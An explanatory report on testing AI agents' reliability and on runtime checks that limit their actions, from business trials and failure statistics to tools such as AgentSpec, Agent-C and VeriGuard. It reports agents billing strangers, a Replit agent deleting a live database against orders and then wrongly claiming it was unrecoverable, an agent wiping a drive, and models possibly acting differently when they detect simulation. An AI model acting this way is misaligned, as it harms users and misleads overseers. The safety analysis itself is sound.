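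Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Both agents had run into a limit on email, but it covered only one of the tools that could send messages to strangers. Someone who tested the email and invoicing tools separately could have found that each worked as intended.

MMM-Bench banned unsolicited messages, and its published results do not mention any comparable spam. The rule may have prevented it, but Andon Labs also used newer models and different tools, so we can't tell from the two trials how much the rule helped.

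### Why the losses do not give a failure rate

One case is enough to show that a failure is possible. If a supplier had claimed that its agent would never bill strangers, a single invoice from the Qwen trial would have disproved it. The best reason to run such trials is that real customers and suppliers produce situations a tester would be unlikely to invent, like the onion contract or the eggs in a café with no stove.

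These runs show much less about how often failures happen, partly because there have been so few. A model with a 45% chance of making a profit on each business would still lose money on all five about one time in 20. The MMM-Bench businesses also opened at the same time, during the holiday season, so a bad week for online advertising could have hurt many of them at once.

None of the organisers gave a person the same money and time for comparison. Most people who started a business with $1,000 might also be at a loss after 77 hours, because a short trial includes the full set-up cost but only a few days of earnings. A business that costs $150 to set up and then earns $20 a day is $90 down after three days, but will have paid for itself by the eighth.

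The customers can be unusual too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines run by agents, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Employees there know how language models fail and enjoy provoking mistakes. An agent might do better with ordinary office workers, or worse with customers who cheat for money rather than fun.

The organisers benefit from attention, which gives them a reason to pick striking anecdotes. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies before release, and a story about 6,000 napkins advertises that work better than an uneventful month would. Anthropic sells the model it tested in Project Vend. But some organisers publish enough for others to check their claims. Bottleneck Labs has released the full records of its agents' actions in the seven-model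 trial, and Andon Labs displays the San Francisco shop's finances on its website.

Simulations solve some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and each model's score is its average final balance over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads one version of the table with $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 is second with $11,182. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon estimates that a good human strategy would end the year with about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

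Agents therefore make money in Andon's simulation but lose money running real businesses. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds, but only in forms its designers thought of. A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now copies the state of its live businesses into simulations, which lets it run the same situation many times. In a simulated copy of the café, Gemini and GPT-5.5 could start with the same stock and notes.

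### Agents compared with freelancers

Unlike the business trials, the Remote Labor Index compares agents with human professionals. It consists of freelance projects that clients paid professionals to complete, and evaluators judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

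That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but the same model lost money in all five of its MMM-Bench businesses. The two results are compatible because a freelance project comes with a client, a description of the work and an agreed payment, whereas an agent that starts a business has to find something people want and persuade them to buy it. The airline's agent is closer to the freelancer because customers come to it. A company that sells finished pieces of work could learn more from the index than from the cafés and shops.

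The index doesn't measure how bad the other 58.7% of results are, so a logo slightly worse than a professional's counts the same as a file that won't open. Because a person judges each project before anyone uses it, the score also doesn't measure what would happen if an agent's mistakes took effect immediately.

### Incidents in live systems

Outside these trials, failures usually become public because somebody complains. Nobody publishes the number of uneventful sessions, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Individual cases can still show how an ordinary task leads to serious damage.

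In an early case, an Air Canada chatbot that could only give information wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. A cap on the refunds that the chatbot could issue would not have prevented this loss, because the chatbot issued none.

Agents with direct access to files and databases can do more damage in one step. In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, reported that he had asked its agent to clear one project's temporary files, a routine task, and that it had applied the instruction to the wrong place and deleted the contents of an entire drive.

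In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent then told him that the deletion could not be undone, but he was able to recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working in development could no longer change live data.

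## Can testing put a limit on the failure rate?

Testing can put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. Establishing a limit of about 1% takes only a few hundred tests, but showing that failures are much rarer than that takes far more. Several of the assumptions behind the calculation also don't hold for agents.

### The rule of three

Suppose the airline draws 300 requests at random from last month's records, runs its agent on each and finds no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

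(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the limit is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of clean tests needed for a 1% limit as 299.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Days of the airline's traffic |
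|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 |

An agent with a true failure rate of 1% will pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. If the airline rewrites the instructions after each failed attempt and tests again with 300 new requests, an agent whose failure rate stays at 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The limit therefore holds only if the airline reports every attempt.

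An agent's failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on 0.5% of requests will get through 300 tests without a mistake only 22% of the time. If the agent fails any tests, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n after one failure and 6.3 ÷ n after two. An agent that mishandles 2% of requests would make about six mistakes in 300 tests, and the airline could then claim only that the rate is below 3.9%.

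Someone also has to decide whether the agent handled each request correctly. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 requests would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

Even 100,000 runs give only a rough estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of eight failures in 100,000 runs of one task. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3 to 16 per 100,000, so the highest plausible rate is more than four times the lowest.

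### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers met the same problem with the computers that fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program can conclude after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. They found that the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is

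t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A clean period therefore gives a 50% chance of another clean period of the same length. If the airline's agent has handled 3,000 requests correctly, it has a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 correctly, but only a 17% chance of getting through a month of 15,000. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they wrote the earlier paper in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By their formula, a 50% chance of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of clean testing.

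Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long a tester would wait to see a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running continuously, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Removing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, increasing the amount of testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure.

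Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait in their example falls to 1.3 years. The airline's agent has a similar advantage over a flight computer, because it handles only 500 requests a day and the airline can run many copies at once on simulated bookings. It also doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. But the simulated requests have to resemble real ones, and each needs a known right answer.

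### Getting more from each test

If failures cluster on certain inputs, testers can learn more by concentrating on those inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on simple mathematical word problems, using about 100,000 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

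They first tested random variants, then sampled more often from variants similar to those the model got wrong. To avoid biasing the estimate, they gave each oversampled variant a smaller weight. If the airline made group bookings half of its tests instead of 5%, for example, each failure on a group booking would count for a tenth as much. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

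The reduction in testing depends on having a complete list of the ways inputs can vary. Such a list is feasible for a word problem with a few blanks to fill, but customers can write anything. The procedure also needs some early failures to guide later sampling. If none of the first samples includes a group with several booking references, the results give no basis for testing more cases of that kind.

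Testers can also design a test around a particular weakness. Suppose the airline suspects that its agent pays whenever a customer mentions a funeral. Its testers devise a trick that would work on 90% of agents with this weakness and 10% of agents without it. Each time the trick fails, the odds that the agent has the weakness fall by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts to shift the odds between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. The trick requires far fewer tests, but it provides evidence only about a weakness that somebody thought of.

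### The assumptions an agent breaks

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the requests the agent will receive, and that the agent stays the same. All three assumptions can fail for a commercial agent.

Testers often run each task several times, and repeated runs of one task are not independent tasks. Suppose the airline runs 30 requests ten times each and sees no failures. If the agent always does the same thing with the same request, the 300 runs contain only 30 pieces of information, and the limit is about 10%, not 1%. In between, statisticians use an effective sample size,

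number of runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.5%. A clean record gives no way to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to compare. A cautious tester would therefore count requests, not runs.

Repeated runs do show how often the agent will fail on one particular request. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores after a few runs per prompt could have quite different failure rates after many. The calculation treats every run as independent, and Broadwater acknowledges that any correlation between runs would make its uncertainty estimates too optimistic.

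An agent's steps also depend on each other, and standard sampling bounds don't apply to such steps, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). The airline can avoid much of this difficulty by counting whole requests and resetting the database before each one, but such a test misses errors that carry over from one request to the next in live use.

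The limit depends on the mix of requests, even when the agent passes every test. If the 300 requests follow the ordinary mix, about 285 are routine and 15 are group bookings. Fifteen tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% on group bookings. If a storm raises the share of group bookings to 40%, the overall failure rate could be 7%, although the 300 tests supported a limit of 1% for ordinary days.

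Finally, a model update may invalidate the record of earlier runs. Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of a safety argument when the model changes but re-estimate all its probabilities from new runs. Littlewood and Strigini were just as cautious about repairing a single fault, and a new model version changes far more.

### Weighting by use and admitting doubt about priors

Testers can account for a changing mix of requests by estimating a failure rate for each kind and weighting it by that kind's share in the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues built a method called HIP-LLM on this idea in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). In their tests, GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one set of reading tasks and 55% on another, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If the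 harder set's share of the work rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's overall success rate falls from 87% to 59%, and Sonnet's falls from 89% to 85%. A company that is unsure of its future mix has good reason to prefer a model whose success rate varies less between tasks.

HIP-LLM also allows for disagreement about what to believe before testing. Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, which describes what the assessor believed beforehand. With few tests, the choice of prior can decide the answer, so HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the range of answers they produce.

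Suppose that before any testing, one airline manager thinks the agent fails on about 1% of group bookings and another thinks 10%. In a simple version of the calculation, the first manager's opinion carries as much weight as 100 tests and the second's as much as 10. After 20 tests without a failure, their estimates are 0.8% and 3.3%. After 300, they are 0.25% and 0.32%, so the initial disagreement hardly matters.

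The resulting range shows only how much the choice of prior matters, though it is easy to mistake for a safety margin. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated 1,900 tests in which the true success rate was 58.6%. With the correct operational profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, which excluded the true value. The true value did fall within a wider interval, 54.5% to 61.0%, that also allowed for luck in the tests.

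HIP-LLM assumes that the company knows its operational profile or can describe its uncertainty about it, and that every task starts afresh. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools need a different kind of model.

### Methods for dependent data

Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions about how errors arise. Suppose the airline checks 99 past requests and ranks them by the size of the refund error, from smallest to largest. If the next request comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that its error will be no larger than the 95th in the ranking. This works for any agent as long as the 100 errors were equally likely to occur in any order, which is no longer true after a storm or a model update.

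Bensalem and colleagues list several methods that relax such conditions.

| Method | What it could give the airline | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction with unequal weights | A limit on the next error that relies more on recent requests | The guarantee weakens as conditions drift, by an amount the airline doesn't know |
| Martingale bounds | A limit on the average chance of failure over a period, even if each request affects the next | It describes the period observed, not next month |
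| Time-to-failure calibration | A lower limit on how many responses the agent produces before an unsafe one | The requests used for calibration must resemble future ones |
| Anytime-valid inference | A limit that stays valid if the airline checks the results every day and stops when it likes | The limits are wider |

According to Bensalem and colleagues, nobody has yet extended these methods to agent runs that vary in length and pass through several layers of checks. The methods can account for dependence between records, but they provide no information about a kind of day that has not occurred.

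### Three models and nine chemicals

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied HIP-LLM to a group of agents that vote on an answer. The agents had to read a page from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard statements it gives for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right statements.

The test covered nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. Three models each read a saved copy of every substance's page ten times, making 270 runs, three of which did not count because of server errors. No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with more than one, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70.

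To calculate overall failure rates, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed, without usage records to base this on, that 80% of future requests would concern harder substances. They then repeated the calculation with 32 different sets of prior assumptions and reported the lowest and highest average failure rates as an "envelope".

| | Failures on harder substances | Envelope, counting runs | Envelope, counting substances |
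|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

The envelopes in the middle column leave out sampling error, so they understate the uncertainty. On the harder substances alone, Gemini's envelope runs from 10.2% to 12.9%, while an ordinary 95% interval for 7 failures in 69 independent runs would run from about 5% to 20%.

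The runs were not independent either. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance. Qwen failed every run on three substances and none on the others, so its 30 failures show only that it fails on those three. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the models failed on 0, 1 and 3 of the seven harder ones. This made the envelopes much wider (last column), and those of the best model and the vote now overlap almost completely. The last figure in the table counts a substance as a failure if the vote was wrong in most runs. If one wrong run is enough, the envelope is 11.6–40.1%.

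By the rule of three, seventy independent runs without a failure would put an upper limit of about 4% on GPT-5-mini's failure rate on harder substances, but seven substances without a failure put the limit at only 35%. Even that limit assumes that the seven are a random sample of the substances the company will ask about, and Tunctürk and colleagues picked them by hand. The models may also have learned these well-known classifications in training instead of reading them from the page.

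### Why the vote did not beat the best model

The system kept a hazard statement if at least two of the three models reported it. Voting helps most when the models are about equally good and fail on different requests. Here one model made no mistakes, so the system would be wrong whenever the other two outvoted it.

If Gemini and Qwen failed independently on the harder substances, both would fail in 10.1% × 42.9% = 4.4% of runs. Weighting this by the 80% share of harder substances gives an overall failure rate of about 3.5%, close to the bottom of the calculated envelope. We would also expect about three runs in which both failed. There were none, because the two models failed on different substances. With so few failing substances, this could easily be luck. Tunctürk and colleagues put the chance of no overlap at 4 in 7.

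In practice the vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. It missed one when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, but Qwen had left out a statement. The calculation did not include this situation. A company that tested only the models would not have found the fault, which was in the rule for combining their answers.

That rule can fail in other ways too, for instance if the software that matches the answers has a bug. If the voting step fails with probability v, and the models would outvote the right answer with probability F, the whole system fails with probability

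v + (1 − v) × F

However many models vote, the overall failure rate can't fall below v. With a voting step that never fails, the calculated envelope is 3.5–6.1%. Tunctürk and colleagues did not measure how often their voting step fails, but a 5% failure rate, assumed here for illustration, would raise the envelope to 8.3–10.8%. The vote would then lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model, whose envelope alone is 8.2–12.6%, and would be clearly worse than the best model alone.

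They also tested the effect of a shared cause of failure among the models and found that it made little difference. But they defined the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failures, and the best model had almost none. The greater danger was that the two weaker models might fail on the same substance. If the one substance Gemini failed on had been among the three Qwen failed on, the two would have failed together in seven runs, and the vote's failure rate would have been about 8% instead of 3.5%.

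How much a majority vote among programs reduces failures depends on whether the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that if three programs each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, their majority vote will be wrong about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, that is roughly one chance in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Demonstrating independence by testing means showing that joint failures are as rare as claimed, which takes as many tests as the voting was supposed to save.

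Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. One program's failure is a sign that the input is hard and that the next program may fail on it too. At the airline, the teacher whose 30 pupils have been offered a coach would be a hard case for any model, so three agents could agree on her refund and all be wrong.

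### What the airline could claim

The airline can use these results to see which tests would support each claim. All the tests in the table have to finish without a failure, and each claim holds only while the deployment stays the same.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mishandles at most 1% of requests on last month's mix | 300 different requests drawn at random | Any other mix |
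| It mishandles at most 1% of routine requests and at most 1% of group bookings | 368 different requests of each kind | A change within either kind |
| It mishandles this one request at most 1% of the time | 300 runs of that request | Every other request |
| It pays a wrong refund on at most 1 request in 10,000 | 30,000 different requests | Any other mix, and how large the wrong refunds are |

The second claim needs 368 tests of each kind, since both limits have to hold at once. The extra work is worthwhile because the claim covers any mix of the two kinds, including the mix during a storm. At 25 group bookings a day, the airline would collect enough real examples in about 15 days. But if the storm mostly strands groups with several booking references, the airline needs a separate limit for those groups. With 20 kinds of request, it would need 597 tests of each with no failures, or about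 12,000 in all.

Most agents will fail some tests. If the airline's agent mishandles 2% of requests, the airline would see about 60 failures in 3,000 tests and could set a limit of about 2.5%. It could plan its staffing around that figure. More tests would bring the limit closer to 2%, but not below it.

To keep a claim current, the airline could have a person check 20 randomly chosen requests a day. Checking 300 would take 15 days, during which the agent would handle 7,500 requests. After a model update, the airline can save time by running the new version on the old test requests before releasing it to customers. If the new version makes the same refunds and changes and tells the customer the same thing, the earlier verdict on that request still applies. A person needs to check only the requests it handles differently.

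The airline cannot establish a limit of one failure in 100,000 from live requests alone. Collecting the 300,000 requests it needs would take 600 days, and suppliers replace their models much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 the following April. By the end of the count, most of the airline's data would come from models it no longer used.

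## What can software limits on an agent's actions guarantee?

A software limit can guarantee that an agent never takes certain actions, however badly its model behaves. An airline can use one to keep its losses from refunds below a fixed sum without testing the agent. But the limit can't guarantee that the agent pays the right refunds.

Engineers have long used this approach for machines that are too complex to verify. A lift has a speed governor that triggers its brakes if the car descends too fast. To find out whether the car could fall to the bottom, an inspector examines the governor and the brakes and can ignore most of the control software.

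The equivalent for an agent is a runtime check, software outside the model that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but a check that compares a refund with $200 needs only a few lines of code, and a programmer can go through every case. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents spend, assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so it requires a check that the agent cannot reach. It also warns that these checks need testing because people write them by hand.

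### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Example at the airline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can refund bookings but cannot delete accounts | It may misuse the tools it has |
| Caps on amount and rate | The agent can refund at most $200 per request and $5,000 a day | Wrong refunds below the caps go through |
| Required order of steps | The agent must look up a booking before refunding it | It may misread the booking |
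| Isolation from live systems | A new version of the agent works on a copy of the database | The protection ends when the new version goes live |
| Reversal of changes | The payment system holds each refund for an hour before sending it | Somebody has to notice the mistake within the hour |

Later events can make an agent's action impossible to reverse. If the agent wrongly takes a passenger off Friday's flight, the airline can restore her booking only until it sells the seat to someone else.

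A cap on computing costs cannot always stop a model in the middle of a response. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting agents' resources and time, that would require support from the model's supplier. Without it, a scaffold can only block the next call. If one call can cost up to 50 cents and the budget is $5, the scaffold must stop making calls once it has spent more than $4.50 to be sure of staying within budget.

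### What a refund cap guarantees

Suppose the airline's runtime check allows one refund per request, of at most $200. At 500 requests a day, refunds can't exceed the $100,000 a day calculated earlier. Updating the model or rewording the policy doesn't change this limit.

The limit of one refund per request is as important as the $200 limit. If the payment system is slow to confirm a refund, the agent may treat it as failed and send it again. Without the one-refund limit, an agent that can act 20 times on one request could pay out $4,000.

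The $100,000 maximum loss also depends on the number of requests, which the check doesn't control. If a storm brings 2,000 requests, the maximum rises to $400,000. A $5,000 cap on total daily refunds removes this dependence, because the agent can't refund more than that in a day, however many customers write.

The lower cap also blocks refunds that customers are owed. Suppose the airline owes 30 customers $140 each on an ordinary day. The total, $4,200, fits under the cap. During a storm it might owe 200 customers $140 each, or $28,000. The agent can pay 35 of them before it reaches the cap, and the other 165 have to wait. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes keeping limits that change often in a separate "operating envelope" with its own version number. The airline could then raise the cap for the day without changing the agent's other instructions. But raising the cap to $28,000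 would also raise the most the airline could lose to $28,000.

Neither cap makes any refund more likely to be correct. An agent can stay within both while paying customers who are owed nothing and refusing those who are owed refunds. If it wrongly pays $200 to each of 25 customers early in the day, it uses up the $5,000 daily limit, and the check then blocks every valid refund until midnight.

### Rules that check each action

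A company can enforce more complicated rules in the same way. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. The airline might write a rule that runs before every refund, checks whether the airline has cancelled the flight, and stops the agent if not. Other responses are to ask a person, take a preset action or have the model reconsider.

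Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written themselves. They gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In most of the other 89 cases, the agent had not written the faulty code the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six stops was unnecessary.

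The study also tested a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks of one kind. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A simulated car obeyed traffic laws in all eight driving scenarios. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the results show that rules can block hazards somebody has already described. Rules written by a language model from a few examples did less well. The household rules written by OpenAI's o1 missed 29% of the dangerous cases. One of them, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

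### Rules about the order of steps

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a shop might require its agent to identify a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. When the model drafts a call to open an order, Agent-C adds the call to the record of earlier steps and uses a logic solver to check whether the longer record would break a rule. If it would, the model has to draft another call. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C returns an error instead of running the call.

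Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that the Princeton group also used. They ran the tests three times and counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Kept all rules, without Agent-C | Kept all rules, with Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
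|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The agents kept every rule because Agent-C never runs a call that would break one, but they still failed more than half of the airline tasks. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the benchmark, which led the Princeton group to drop 24 of the 50 tasks. But the agents also failed about a fifth to a quarter of the retail tasks without breaking a rule. A runtime check can't ensure that the agent issues a refund when one is due, even though it can block a wrong one.

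Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C allows will comply with the written rules, but they assume that nothing else changes the data between the check and the call. At the airline, a clerk might refund a booking after the agent's check but before the agent's own refund goes through. To prevent a double refund, the payment system would have to repeat the check at the moment it pays.

### Verified code with unverified inputs

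A company may want mathematical proof that a check does what it should. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a request in plain English into a short program and a list of conditions it must meet. Their system tests the program, then passes it to a verifier, which tries to prove that the program always meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

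The proof covers the program but not its inputs, which a language model fills in by reading the agent's text while the agent is running. Suppose the verifier has proved that the airline's program approves a refund only when the flight status is "cancelled". If the model reads "delayed" as "cancelled", the program will approve a wrong refund while still meeting the proven condition. The airline could avoid this by taking the status directly from its database. The model may also misunderstand the original request, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check that the conditions express what the user meant.

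VeriGuard made no mistakes in a test of which hospital staff may see which patient data. In a test of which users may do what on websites, the version that used GPT-4o blocked 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it blocked.

How much blocking an action reduces task completion depends on what the agent can do next. Miculicich and colleagues compared several ways for VeriGuard to respond to a forbidden action, in tests where an attacker had tampered with what the agent read. When VeriGuard ended the task, the agent completed nothing. When it blocked only the forbidden action, the agent completed 38.1% of its tasks. When it sent the agent the broken rule and prompted it for a new plan, the agent completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of the attacks succeeded. Prompting for a new plan and also blocking the forbidden tool call stopped all the attacks, and the agent completed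 63.3%. The chance to try again may also be why agents completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it.

### Warnings based on estimated risk

A fixed rule acts only when the next action would break it, which may be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), formerly called Pro2Guard, is designed to predict the danger sooner. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one situation leads to another in recorded runs. From these counts, it calculates the chance that the robot will stay safe. If that chance falls below a chosen threshold, such as 90%, ProbGuard warns the robot or stops it.

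In simulated household tasks, ProbGuard's warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as before. Its strictest setting stopped the agent instead, which reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In simulated driving, ProbGuard's warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms.

With enough recorded runs, the error in ProbGuard's estimate has a mathematical limit. Wang, Wei and colleagues used only 30 runs for each driving scenario, far fewer than needed for that limit to hold, to see whether the warnings were useful with little data. ProbGuard also doesn't update its counts while the agent is working, so at the airline, counts from ordinary days could give a misleading estimate during a storm.

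### Contracts that allow some failures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, restate the resulting guarantee, which has three numbers, p, δ and k:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during a session.
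- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share recovers to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose the airline has ten soft rules, such as confirming the amount before paying, and chooses p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent must break no hard rule in at least 99% of sessions. Also in at least 99% of sessions, whenever the agent breaks two or more soft rules at once, it must return to breaking at most one within three steps. In this definition, δ is the shortfall in soft-rule compliance that the airline tolerates, here one rule in ten, although Bensalem and colleagues describe it as setting a level of confidence.

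Unlike a refund cap, this guarantee depends on an estimate of p from observed sessions, so it has the same weaknesses as any other failure rate.

Bhardwaj's drift theorem concerns how far an agent moves away from its expected behaviour over time. The drift score D combines broken rules with changes in the agent's mix of actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that D changes according to

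change in D = (α − γD) × time + random noise

Here α is how fast the agent drifts on its own, and γ is how strongly the contract corrects that drift. In the long run, D averages α ÷ γ. If α is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.1, the average is 0.2.

The theorem assumes that α, γ and the size of the noise stay constant. A model update could triple α to 0.06 and raise the average to 0.6. The theorem also guarantees an average below 1 whenever γ is greater than α, but this bound is weak because 1 is the top of the scale.

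Bhardwaj tested seven models in 1,980 sessions. Agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 breaches of soft rules per session that agents without contracts missed. These figures don't measure how many breaches the checks prevented.

### The argument for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the information it needs arrives at different times. They distinguish three questions:

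- **Intent:** does the plan match what the user asked for and what the policy allows?
- **Environment:** is the world in a state for which the company has approved the agent?
- **Execution:** does the action itself go safely?

Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. Before it sets off, a check can confirm that the caregiver sending it is allowed to do so. Only current sensor data can show that one room is closed for a medical procedure. A check can make the robot stop for a resident who steps into the corridor only if it runs while the robot is moving.

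Suppose the robot receives the same request and makes the same plan on two days, but the room is closed on one of them. A check based only on the plan must give the same result on both days, so it will be wrong on one. Similarly, the robot may start two trips under the same conditions and collide with someone on only one of them. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages either leaves one question unanswered or answered too late, or combines the three stages in one component.

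The conclusion is weaker than it first sounds, because a single program that checks at three different times counts as three layers in their argument. They have shown when checks must happen, but not how many programs a company needs. They do have a practical reason to separate the layers, since an auditor can then measure each one.

The third layer matters more for robots than for the airline's agent, because a robot's movement can go wrong at any moment, whereas a refund is a single payment. The airline could check that the policy allows the refund, that the flight is cancelled and nobody has already paid the refund, and that the payment goes through once for the right amount. Some existing systems don't fit in one layer. Bensalem and colleagues place Agent-C in the intent layer, but when the agent acts, Agent-C also looks up who owns an order and how they paid.

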